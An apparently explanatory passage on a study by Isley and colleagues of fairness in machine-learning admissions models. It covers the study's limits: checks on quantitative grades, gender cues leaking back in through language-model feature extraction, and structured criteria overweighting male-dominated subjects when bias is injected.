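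The test somewhat favoured the criteria, because the researchers based them on the officers' scoring guide and then judged the admitted class by the officers' scores. As a check, they repeated the experiment with first-year grades in quantitative courses, and the criteria again selected better students than the text vectors did. That check covered only students who had enrolled, so it can't show how rejected applicants would have done.

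Extracting the features with a language model could also reintroduce gender. When Isley and colleagues swapped the gender cues and extracted the features again, most features changed little on average, but some shifted detectably. They did not repeat the extraction with another language model.

The criteria also offer little protection when the bias concerns a legitimate feature. In another experiment, the researchers raised the scores of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. The model using the criteria still passed the swap test and admitted more women than the model using text vectors. But it learned to give those subjects too much weight, and as the injected bias grew, the applicants it admitted eventually had lower true scores than those admitted by the text-vector model.
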